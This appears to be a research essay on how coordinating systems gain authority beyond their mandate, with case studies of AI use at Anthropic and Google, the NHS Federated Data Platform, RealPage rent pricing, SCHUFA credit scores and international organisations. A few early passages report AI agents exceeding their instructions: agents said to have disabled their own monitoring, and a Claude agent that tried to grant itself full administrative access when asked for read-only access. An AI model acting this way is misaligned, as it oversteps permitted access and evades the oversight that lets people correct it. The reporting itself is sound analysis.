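| Google, April 2026 | New code that AI wrote, subject to engineers' approval | 75% |
| Sonar's respondents, for 2025 | Code that AI wrote or significantly helped with, by their own estimate | 42% on average |

Google's 88% and Anthropic's 26% are not directly comparable, because a code change may be a single corrected line, whereas "leading" a piece of research under supervision is a much larger role. Even if the remaining 12% of Google's code changes needed no human help and no part of Anthropic's work was fully autonomous, Google did not necessarily hand over more.

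The speed of the change at Anthropic matters more here than its exact size. If the estimate is roughly right, the share of work that AI led grew more than twenty-fold in six months, while the hospital example allowed six years. One reason may be that Claude's judgement improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On Aghion and Tirole's account, this improvement gives people less reason to check.

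People may also have no time to check. By June 2026, human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time, and software screened more than a billion of their actions over the month. Spending one second on each of those actions would have taken about 1,700 full-time staff. No company could check that many by hand, so the people in charge have to choose which actions to review or let software choose.

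None of this shows that AI decides what these companies do. Their managers chose to delegate, can see much of the result and employ some of the people best able to judge it. Evidence from these companies is therefore a poor guide to how a hospital would fare, because its managers could not rebuild the service they use.

### More than twenty other companies

There is less evidence from ordinary firms. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. AI had no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required.

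That last finding is mild evidence against the second step of the claim, which might have led us to expect a general loss of skill. But a job can still require skills that its workers have lost. A hospital might require managers to know how to place patients by telephone years after any of them last did it. The same article describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who warn that repeated requests for approval may wear down people's attention, and that prolonged automation may erode the skills they need to supervise. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, which supports the first warning.

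### Agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026, OpenAI described cases where its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorised (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

Such an agent exceeds its mandate through its own actions, even if nobody has come to depend on it. The hospital service gains authority even though it only gives advice. Tighter access controls would stop an agent from changing settings it should not change, but they would not limit the service's authority, because every recommendation it makes is within its mandate. The two problems can still make each other worse, because an agent that nobody checks can more easily exceed its mandate.

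Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not seek power in unauthorised ways and should show restraint with the power it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its October 2025 version, limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions and rules out gathering resources such as data, credentials or computing power as an end in itself. A model could follow both sets of rules and still acquire real authority through the habits of the people it advises. Another part of the constitution, about whether people would on reflection endorse the way they rely on Claude, is more relevant to that.

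Evidence on whether models follow such rules is patchy. In one incident at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, but the automated check blocked it. Inside the company, that check blocked about one action in 47,000 in August 2026, or more than 21,000 that month. This is hard to interpret as a rate of disobedience because it includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the check missed.

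There is also some evidence of restraint. When Claude Code stopped work on its own, it was asking for missing passwords or access in 12% of cases and for approval of an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent that asks for access on one occasion may take it without asking on another.

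### What outsiders can check

Almost all these figures come from the companies whose products they describe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on how far AI automates AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Outside access only partly solves this problem. The evaluation group METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

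Even a company that hid nothing would see only part of how people use its AI. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture this use. Much of the rest reaches the company through its API, which other firms use to build Claude into their products, and Anthropic finds that automated use dominates there. Of the actions that agents take through the API, 87% show some human involvement on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detects human involvement where there is none. The company also cannot reliably link separate requests into one piece of work, or see whether a customer's staff review the output afterwards.

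If the hospital service ran on Claude, Anthropic would see separate requests about beds and operating theatres. It could count them and might notice that their number doubled every year. Only the hospitals would know which placements their managers would have chosen themselves, and they would have stopped recording this by year six.

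## Case studies of a health data platform, a rent-pricing service and credit scores

Chat logs and coding sessions mostly record one person working with one assistant. Evidence about organisations that pool their records is in contracts, court files and parliamentary hearings. A good deal of it concerns three systems: the NHS Federated Data Platform in England, RealPage's rent-pricing software in the United States, and the credit scores of the German agency SCHUFA. The NHS platform is the most similar to the service in the hospital example and provides the best evidence on dependence. The other two provide better evidence on authority, because setting a rent or refusing a loan is a definite decision that somebody must have made.

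### What the NHS platform joins up

In November 2023, NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, awarded the contract for its Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a consortium led by Palantir, an American data company. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the platform sits on top of hospitals' existing systems and shows their data in one view, without copying everything into a central database. Somebody scheduling an operation would otherwise have to check several systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatres are free.

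Each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or similar services) and each integrated care board (which plans services for an area) has its own copy of the platform and legally controls the data in it. NHS England runs a national copy, and trusts remove names and NHS numbers from the data they share with it. Much of the joining therefore happens inside a single trust, whereas the service in the hospital example joins twenty hospitals. The boards, however, use data from several organisations. At a hearing in June 2026, transcribed in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the health minister Preet Kaur Gill described visiting the head of her local board, who could see how many ambulances were waiting outside a hospital at that moment. This helped him decide where to send resources.

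The platform's mandate is to inform NHS staff. Gill told the committee that the NHS controls the data, how people use it and who has access. In a debate that April, her predecessor had called the platform "fundamentally an NHS construct" and objected to people treating it as one company's product. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th April 2026* (2026) reproduces the debate from Hansard, the official record.

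The witnesses described tools for managing waiting lists, operating theatres, beds and discharges, and none described the platform as choosing anyone's treatment. If staff always worked down a waiting list in the order on the screen, whoever designed the ordering would have some real authority over who waited longest. But the witnesses gave no figures on how often staff depart from that order. The case therefore offers almost no evidence on the third step of the claim, in which dependence turns into authority.

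Martin Wrigley, an MP who campaigns against the contract, told the hearing that NHS England had stopped requiring permission for each project in the area where local data passes to the national copy, and had given Palantir's engineers administrator access. Gill replied that access had not changed. She said a data protection document had mentioned only NHS staff when it should have covered other authorised users, and that all access was temporary and audited. The auditors are a separate team within NHS England. If Wrigley was right, NHS England widened the mandate by granting the engineers access, so this would not be a case of authority building up through use. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of patient information, raised concerns about the matter with ministers.

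### Uptake and disputed benefits

Several counts of the platform's users are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Trusts signed up, June 2026 | 170 |
| Trusts where the platform was live, June 2026 | 139 |
| Acute trusts that NHS England counted as using it, end of March 2026 | 117 of 134 |
| Integrated care boards working with it, June 2026 | 35 of 36 |
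| Trusts supposedly benefiting that had not used it, according to campaigners | 29 |

The last figure comes from freedom of information requests reported in Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). It isn't clear whether all 29 trusts were among the 117. If they were, only 88 acute trusts would have been using the platform, and NHS England would have missed its contractual target of 100.

The benefits are harder to establish. The government credits the platform with helping 100,000 patients have procedures, and has put its potential benefit at up to £2.4 billion over time. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health policy think-tank, told the committee that nobody knows what would have happened without the platform. Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester, warned against judging it by the length of waiting lists. Better data lets a hospital remove people who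 have died, had their treatment elsewhere or no longer need it. If a hospital removes 1,500 such people from a list of 10,000, the list shrinks by 15%, but the other 8,500 will wait as long as before unless the hospital does more operations.

Foxglove, a legal campaign group that has opposed Palantir's NHS work since 2020, found that about a third of trusts using the platform's tools were doing fewer operations than before. That doesn't show that the tools caused harm, for the same reason that the government's figures don't show that they helped. In February 2026, Imperial College London won the contract for an independent evaluation, but its final report is not due until 2029.

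Both Scobie and Hennessy thought the gains went mainly to organisations that had relied on spreadsheets and paper. Hennessy agreed with the committee's chair that these organisations were also most at risk of lock-in, since they had built everything on the new platform. A trust with a mature system gains less and can leave more easily. This fits the first two steps of the claim quite well, though it is one expert's judgement and not a measurement.

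### Whether trusts had to join

A service can be hard to refuse when nineteen neighbours use it, even without an order, but in England there was also something close to an order. NHS England's planning framework of October 2025 aimed for all hospital, community and mental health providers to be using the platform's core products by 2028–29, and its guidance stated that trusts "should" sign up. Eight months later, officials told the committee that this was not a mandate and that they had since clarified that trusts with better local tools could keep them. In response to an MP's question, an official confirmed that the original wording had been "should" rather than "could".

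Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, took the number of trusts that had signed up as evidence of demand. Wrigley replied that the trusts had no option. Sign-up figures cannot settle this, because a trust would be counted whether it wanted the platform or felt obliged to take it. Gill said she would be happy to look at the proposed rollout again.

Any pressure the trusts felt came from NHS England, which already had the job of setting their priorities. If local organisations lost some control over their choice of software, they lost it mostly to a public body with a recognised right to guide them rather than to Palantir, although Palantir benefited.

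One integrated care board, Greater Manchester's, stayed out. Hennessy said the board's own system could match anything the platform did for a board and also included records from family doctors and social care. A later opinion piece in *Computer Weekly*, *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*, objected that the committee was comparing different kinds of tool. Manchester's system helps planners find patterns, while the national platform helps hospital staff, including those in Greater Manchester, act on individual cases. The objection is a good one, because Manchester's experience shows that a well-prepared planning board can do without the platform, but not that a busy hospital could.

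### Leaving in March 2027

NHS England had committed itself to only an initial three years, from March 2024 to March 2027, according to its *Contract explainer*. NHS England may then extend the contract by two years and by two further single years, to March 2031. As one MP pointed out at the hearing, the contract would end in 2027 unless the government chose to extend it, although people usually call that date a "break clause". The government had to give notice by December 2026.

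The contract also provides for a change of supplier. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that a comprehensive exit schedule requires Palantir to help plan a new tender and move the data (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, 2025). Officials added at the hearing that the NHS owns the intellectual property in the tools and in the platform's common data model, a standard way of recording information such as dates, patients and beds.

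Those terms cover data better than they cover working methods. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault with a safety deposit box for each trust. A trust that moved to another bank could take its belongings, but would leave behind some of the tools it had used to build them. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, said Palantir would by now have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and which questions they ask of their data. He advised the committee to get a warranty that the common data model contained nothing belonging to a supplier. Wrigley said the contract leaves "know-how" entirely with Palantir.

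The NHS was also losing people who could have managed a move. The government had told integrated care boards to halve their staff, and Hennessy said the service had lost digital experts it needed. He thought it relied too much on suppliers' skills because it had failed to develop its own workforce. Gill argued that the platform was especially valuable to boards facing such cuts. Both may be right, in which case dependence on the platform grew partly because of a budget decision. The claim predicts that using the system erodes fallback skills, but some of the skills in this case were lost through redundancies.

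In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) urged the government to use the 2027 date to leave the platform. The report identified Palantir as the committee's most worrying example of reliance on a few suppliers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. In July, the Health and Social Care Committee also recommended dropping the platform. Its letter to Gill cited public mistrust, doubts about effectiveness and the availability of alternatives, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026).

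The original tender, including the business case, had taken more than 15 months. At that pace, the NHS would have had to start a new tender by the end of 2025, about six months before the June hearing, to have a new supplier in March 2027. Hennessy still thought a change was possible, depending on what the NHS wanted to buy. Thompson told the committee that procurement and transition usually take one to three years, and that work on new features would have to stop while the replacement caught up. An official declined to say whether a new supplier could be in place by March, because the contract review was still under way.

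Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the review found it would be too disruptive to replace Palantir within four months. Foxglove replied the same day in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026), pointing out that the contract already obliges Palantir to provide bridging support for up to 24 months after it ends. Ministers therefore did not need a replacement by March.

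This answers the argument about four months, which was the reported reason. Leaving would still have been difficult, because the NHS would have had to choose and install a replacement within two years. But 24 months from March 2027 is March 2029, the date to which ministers then extended the contract. Palantir could have kept the platform running for those two years under either plan, but the campaigners' plan would have made it a departing supplier with a duty to help its successor. Under the government's plan, it remains the current supplier and the NHS can keep developing the platform. According to the campaign group EveryDoctor in *Palantir and the NHS*, the government told MPs it had chosen the extension to protect continuity of care.

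The health minister James Frith announced the decision on 16 November 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and told MPs that the NHS must avoid over-dependence. A new tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. It will emphasise open standards. Foreign firms may bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

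A tender that begins in July 2027 and takes 18 months will finish in January 2029, leaving the winner about two months to take over from Palantir. If it begins after September, it will finish after the contract ends. Unless the 18 months include the handover, the NHS will probably need the bridging support or one of the two remaining extensions. Imperial's final report may also come too late to inform the choice, as it did this time. Foxglove fears that the end date will slip. It reports in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) that Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the company would use the time to position itself for future contracts.

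The case is good evidence of dependence, because ministers who said they wanted to avoid relying on one supplier still judged that they could not replace it in the time they had. It is also evidence that customers sometimes try to take back control, because the same ministers set an end date less than three years into the contract. The NHS had a single purchaser and a single end date, which should have made a threat to leave as a group credible. But it also needed a replacement, and nobody had started building one.

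### RealPage and the rent on a flat

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each available flat, usually every day. Its mandate was to recommend, and landlords remained free to charge something else. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company under competition law. They alleged that competing landlords had agreed to give RealPage information they would normally keep from one another, such as the rents on signed leases, the length of those leases and how many flats stood empty. The software then used the combined information to recommend rents to all of them.

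The lease records that RealPage pooled were more useful to landlords than anything they could look up themselves, because the leases showed what tenants had agreed to pay after any discount, such as a free month. Rents advertised online show only what landlords hope to get. The Justice Department quoted a RealPage executive as saying there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that held the whole industry back.

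How often landlords followed the recommendations depends on how one counts. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. RealPage put the figure for new leases at less than half. The Justice Department also gave an average below half for new leases in its complaint, but argued that this understated the software's influence, because most final rents were close to the recommendation even when a landlord had changed it. For example, a manager who would have charged $1,900 but settles on $1,980 after seeing a recommendation of $2,000 has formally rejected it, even though her price has moved four fifths of the way towards it.

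RealPage also made it easier to accept a recommendation than to override it, according to the complaint. Landlords could set the software to accept its own recommendations automatically within certain limits, while a manager who wanted to override one had to give a reason. RealPage's pricing advisers discussed such cases with landlords. This resembles the default assignments that Yasseri and colleagues describe.

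A landlord has much less to gain from undercutting rivals than the sellers in Normann and colleagues' experiment, who could take every customer by doing so. Suppose a building has 300 flats, of which 285 are let at $2,000 a month. If cutting all rents by 5% filled the remaining 15, the landlord would gain $28,500 a month from the new tenants and lose $28,500 from the existing ones. The landlord would be no better off even with every flat let, and so has little reason to reject a recommendation that keeps rents high.

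RealPage replied that its customers were completely free to reject recommendations, that the software recommended lower rents as well as higher ones, and that rents had risen because of a housing shortage. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found some support for the company's position, since landlords who used pricing software cut rents more readily in a downturn. But they also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the average rent of the flats affected. In December 2024, White House economists put the cost at about $70 a month.

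If the Justice Department was right, landlords gained as a group because each of them lost independent judgement. They had no reason to resent this, because tenants paid for it. Tenants and governments resisted instead. Tenants sued, San Francisco banned such software in 2024, and New York passed a statewide law in 2025.

The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The company agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends a rent, and to train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old. It also agreed not to model local effects for areas smaller than a state, to change features that held rents up, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

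These terms still allow RealPage to recommend rents and landlords to accept every recommendation. The government targeted the pooled data rather than asking managers to use more judgement. That may well work better, because a manager who knows only public prices cannot accidentally coordinate with her rivals, even if she always follows the software. The same remedy would not suit the hospitals, because the pooled data is the whole benefit for them.

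RealPage also complicates the second step of the claim. Landlords had set rents without the software before and could presumably have done so again. They seem to have followed it largely because it was profitable, so the software may have gained real authority without landlords depending on it much.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

SCHUFA holds records on about 68 million people in Germany. Banks, shops and telephone companies tell it who has opened an account, borrowed money or failed to pay, and it sells them scores that predict whether a customer will make future payments. SCHUFA always maintained that it supplies information and that lenders make the decisions.

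A woman known in the court papers as OQ tested this after a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. It gave her the score and an outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

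Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's defence left a gap in that protection. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA has made no decision and owes no explanation. The lender may owe one but doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so a person refused a loan can't demand an explanation from SCHUFA or get one from the lender.

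The Court of Justice closed the gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was plainly automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a bank loan, a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The Court left German judges to decide whether a German statute gave SCHUFA the authorisation it needed, though it expressed serious doubts.

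The Court's test is close to a legal test for real authority, because it looks at what happened to people with poor scores rather than at the lender's formal right to decide. But it is easier to meet than a test for real authority, since a lender might have refused most of those people anyway after looking at their income and debts. The Court did not need to ask how many refusals the score changed, because it wanted to make sure that somebody had to explain the result.

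SCHUFA responded that its customers say the score matters but usually does not decide the outcome alone. If that is true, many of its scores may fall outside the ruling. A lender can also try to avoid the ruling by having a clerk look at each application. Ben Green's survey of human oversight gives reason to doubt that the clerk would change many results, and the ruling would still apply if the clerk nearly always followed the score. It is unclear how independent of the score the clerk must be, because the Court did not quantify "strongly".

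Some German courts have since awarded damages against SCHUFA, while others have dismissed claims because the claimant could not show that a lender had relied heavily on the score. This is a weakness in the test, because a person who was refused a loan has to prove how the lender made its decision.

The Court of Justice made the right to an explanation more practical in February 2025, in a case against the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A telephone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of her credit score. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the agency had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

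Lawmakers have moved more slowly. In 2024 the German government proposed adding a section on scoring to its data protection law, but the coalition collapsed before parliament passed it. A revised EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention and an explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. The EU's AI Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. SCHUFA has moved to a simpler score, which people can work out for themselves from twelve published criteria.

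Lenders could still use the score. The judges accepted that SCHUFA might be making the decision and attached duties to that role. For the hospitals, the equivalent would be a ruling that the operator must explain placements to patients as if it had decided on them, even if the contract calls them advice. Those explanations might also help the duty managers.

### How far chosen cases can be trusted

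All three systems are famous because people objected to them, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose 20 of 100 systems that pool data have gained authority beyond their mandate. If half of those 20 cause a public dispute, but only 5% of the other 80 do, the public will hear about 10 systems that gained authority and 4 that did not. About 71% of the systems known to the public would then have gained authority, compared with 20% of all systems.

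For the fourth step, the claim that authority grows and nobody takes it back, the bias probably runs the other way, because a case reaches a court or a parliament only if somebody resists. If the tenants, OQ and the campaigners had kept quiet, little would have been written about RealPage, SCHUFA or Palantir's contract. Authority would be most likely to last in systems whose users are contented or whose victims never notice, and those systems leave few records. We can therefore infer very little about how common resistance is from its presence in all three cases.

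The records are also slanted. A complaint sets out one party's case, a settlement leaves many of the facts undecided, and MPs choose their witnesses. Campaigners and ministers both pick the NHS figures that suit them. The courts in SCHUFA's case made findings about lending in general, but didn't need to measure how much each bank relied on the score.

A few cases can show that something is possible, and that steps which seemed to belong together can occur separately. The NHS became dependent on its platform, but there is no public evidence that the platform decides who gets treatment. RealPage appears to have shaped rents even though its customers could have managed without it. Neither case includes every step from usefulness to lasting authority, and SCHUFA's does only if we assume that lenders had no good substitute for its scores.

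A fairer test would choose its cases before anyone knew how they would turn out. Britain publishes government contracts in a register called Contracts Finder, which includes the NHS agreement with Palantir. Researchers could take every contract from a single year that linked records across organisations, including unremarkable contracts and those the buyer later cancelled, and check after five and ten years who was making the decisions. They would need to record at the start what each system was allowed to do, because the people who remembered might have left by year ten.

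## History of coordinating bodies that gained or lost powers

An international organisation's founding treaty lists what it may do, so researchers can compare its original powers with those it has decades later. Governments have founded hundreds of these organisations and closed many of them, mostly long before AI, so they are a less selective sample than systems that became known through a court case or parliamentary hearing. Magazine rankings and credit ratings are also useful because they show private companies influencing organisations that never agreed to take their advice.

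### Spillover and the European treaties

In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. The political scientist Ernst Haas studied it in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) and used the word "spillover" for the way joint work in one area creates pressure for joint work in the next. For example, a common steel market works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so governments that want the market to succeed have a reason to coordinate freight rates too. Haas also expected trade unions, business groups and political parties to take their demands to the new central body once its decisions affected them, and then to support giving it more power.

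Something similar could happen to the twenty hospitals. Bed recommendations are more useful if the service knows which nurses are on duty, and staffing recommendations are more useful if the hospitals share a pool of nurses. The service only has to be useful to grow in this way, so the growth could begin before any hospital depended on it.

Spillover cannot by itself give the European Union (EU) a new formal power. Under the principle of conferral, the EU has only the powers its members give it in the treaties, and every member has to ratify any treaty change. The Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in 1993 and led to the euro, was therefore a grant of authority, even if spillover helps explain why governments wanted it.

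Environmental law is harder to classify. The Treaty of Rome of 1957 gave the European Community, the EU's predecessor, no power over the environment, but ministers from the member states began passing environmental laws in the 1970s. They relied on their power to harmonise rules for the common market, and on a clause that let them pursue the treaty's aims by unanimous vote where it gave them no specific power. The member states did not add an environmental chapter to the treaty until 1987. For more than a decade, the Community made environmental law without an express mandate. No member government objected strongly enough to veto it, but the national parliaments that had ratified the original treaty had not consented.

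Lawyers call a legal power a "competence", and this kind of growth "competence creep" or "creeping competence". Garben (2017) relates it to what political scientists call "integration by stealth", meaning integration without an open political mandate. *Revisiting Creeping Competences in the EU* (Citi, 2014) describes a later case, in which ordinary legislation extended a treaty power over civilian research to security and defence research, which national governments had always reserved for themselves. Citi's explanation is that the treaty, like any contract, could not foresee every case, so somebody had to fill the gaps later. According to *Interpretation and "Soft Integration"*, the legal scope of the common trade policy changed very little after 1957, and the Community adapted by reinterpreting it. The hospitals' contract has a similar gap if it allows advice on "the placement of patients"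 without settling whether that includes advice on which wards to close.

Majone (2002) calls it a myth that centralisation in Europe is inevitable. He accepts that the range of subjects kept growing, but argues that the new powers were of a different kind. Early policy aimed at total harmonisation, which left member states no power of their own over a subject, and later methods moved away from that. Counting subjects would therefore exaggerate the growth in European powers. Similarly, a hospital service that went from advising on three subjects to twelve might leave managers more freedom on each.

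### The empty chair and Brexit

In 1965 the European Commission, which proposes Community laws, wanted to give the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more say over the budget. Majority voting among ministers was also due to expand the following January. France's president, Charles de Gaulle, objected and kept French ministers away from Council meetings for about seven months. France returned after the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966, which recorded the French view that, when a member's very important interests were at stake, ministers should keep talking until they agreed. For most of the next two decades, governments seldom outvoted one another.

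Haas had not expected that one leader could stop the process like this, so he revised his theory and in 1975 published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. But de Gaulle had blocked further growth without undoing much of what already existed. The Commission kept its right to propose laws, the common market continued, and governments expanded majority voting in 1987 to complete the single market. Similarly, if the region's largest hospital stopped sending its bed counts for seven months, it might win a right to refuse any recommendation that threatened one of its wards, but the service would go on placing patients.

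*The End of Creeping Competence?* (Pollack, 2000) describes another backlash in the 1990s, when opposition to centralisation threatened to halt or even reverse the growth of EU policy-making. Such opposition has limited spending more than regulation. EU spending has stayed at roughly 1% of its members' income, apart from a large programme of borrowing after the pandemic, while new regulation has continued. The courts have sometimes intervened too. In 2000 the EU Court of Justice struck down a ban on most tobacco advertising because the power to improve the common market was not a general power to regulate it. Legislators passed a narrower ban three years later.

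The United Kingdom voted to leave the EU in 2016, left in January 2020 and recovered the formal authority it had given the EU. It had few experienced trade negotiators because the EU had negotiated trade deals on its behalf for four decades, so in 2017 it hired a former New Zealand ambassador to the World Trade Organization as its chief adviser on trade negotiations. This is good evidence that a government can lose a skill by handing over a task. Britain signed a trade agreement with Japan in October 2020, a little over four years after the vote, which suggests that a government can rebuild a lost skill fairly quickly if it can hire from elsewhere.

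Leaving the EU gave Britain the legal power to change its own product rules, but real authority was harder to recover. The government planned to replace the EU's CE safety mark with a British one on many goods, then decided in 2023 to keep accepting the CE mark indefinitely. Manufacturers who sell to the EU need the CE mark anyway, and few wanted to test their products twice. Britain has often chosen to leave its rules on these goods in line with the EU's.

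### Expertise and mission creep

Governments argue about EU powers in public, but less visible organisations can gain influence through the work of their staff. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, argue that these bodies are more than tools of the states that created them. They trace the staff's authority to people's respect for impersonal rules and to the staff's control of expertise and information. Both give staff authority partly because the organisation seems neutral. The World Bank, for example, has influenced development policy far more than its share of aid money would suggest, because it employed so many of the recognised experts.

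Some of this influence comes from deciding what words mean. The UN's refugee agency shapes decisions about who counts as a refugee, and so who receives protection, without overruling any government. The operator of the hospital service could gain similar influence by defining what counts as a free bed. If a bed is free only when a nurse is available for it, a hospital with ten empty beds and no spare nurses would be recorded as full.

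"Mission creep" is the expansion of an organisation's work beyond its original task. Barnett and Finnemore use programmes that train police officers in other countries to illustrate how it can happen. Professional police need courts to try the people they arrest, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so the help grows into reforms to the whole legal system. This resembles spillover, but the staff's understanding of how to do the job properly drives it. International officials can even move into subjects where they have neither a mandate nor expertise. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* (Littoz-Monnet, 2017) shows how officials did this with bioethics standards by bringing in outside experts.

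Barnett and Finnemore note, however, that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed expanding those bodies. They acknowledge the objection that the rules and definitions these organisations spread are mostly ones that powerful states already favour, in which case the authority belongs to the states. They reply that only detailed study of each case can settle this. Barnett and Finnemore show by example how expertise can produce authority, but they do not count the organisations whose experts stayed within their mandate.

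### How often delegated authority grew

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores the formal powers of 76 international organisations for each year from 1950, or from their founding, to 2010. It rates two kinds of authority from 0 to 1. Delegation is authority that states give to independent bodies such as secretariats and courts. Pooling is authority that states exercise jointly, for instance by majority vote, so that a single government cannot block a decision. In the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. Most of the growth came after 1992.

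| Change, 76 organisations, 1950–2010 | Delegation | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 44 | 37 |
| Fell | 5 | 12 |
| No change | 27 | 27 |

Growth was therefore much more common than decline, but delegation did not change in more than a third of the organisations. Hooghe and colleagues also found almost no association between how much authority an organisation typically had and how much that authority changed. "Delegation does not appear to feed on itself," they write. This counts against the fourth step of the claim, in which authority keeps growing once a system has it. The test is fairly weak, though, because it compares whole histories rather than checking whether a gain in one year made another more likely in the next.

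The scores also come from written rules, so they mostly record authority that governments granted. A secretariat that drafts proposals gets the same score whether ministers adopt a tenth of its drafts or all of them. Hooghe and colleagues found only two cases in which a secretariat had the right to make final decisions, one of them the High Authority that Haas studied. In all other cases, the secretariat's formal role was limited to setting the agenda. The hospital service has a comparable role, and the real authority of such a role could grow a great deal without changing the score. *The International Authority Database*, which covers 34 organisations between 1920 and 2013 and concentrates on institutional powers, likewise finds that states remain largely in control of most of the organisations.

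Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering cooperation*, point to the founding contract to explain why some organisations gained authority and others did not. Where governments left the purpose open-ended, they could discover new uses for cooperation over time and delegate more. According to Lenz (2018), in *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations*, taking on more subjects also tends to increase an organisation's authority, while public debate tends to contain it.

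Governments also copy one another's institutions. *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (Lenz, 2017) reports ten working copies of the EU Court of Justice, most of them in Africa. The Southern African Development Community had earlier created another copy, a tribunal, under pressure from the EU. When the tribunal ruled against Zimbabwe in a human rights case, President Robert Mugabe's government refused to comply and persuaded other members first to sideline the tribunal and then to abolish it. The tribunal had plenty of formal authority, but too few governments needed it enough to defend it.

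### How many organisations died

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, tracked 561 international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. In *What Kills International Organizations?* she identifies outside shocks, such as wars, as a leading cause.

When an organisation ends, its powers do not necessarily return to its members. Governments replaced or merged 101 of the 218 organisations that ended, so another body probably took over much of their work. Another 110 dissolved, expired or stopped doing anything. Joint work therefore seems to have ended in about half of these cases, or for about one in five of all 561 organisations. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end than those dealing with security, and more likely to have a successor if they did.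 A hospital region might similarly replace its operator several times without going back to using the telephone.

A coordinating body could also last for decades and gain powers, yet still come to an end. In 1856 the European powers set up a commission to clear the mouth of the Danube for shipping. They expected it to finish within two years, but it lasted until 1939. By then it had its own ships, police and courts, and had issued binding rules without its members' direct approval. It ended because the balance of power in the region changed, not because it had stopped being useful.

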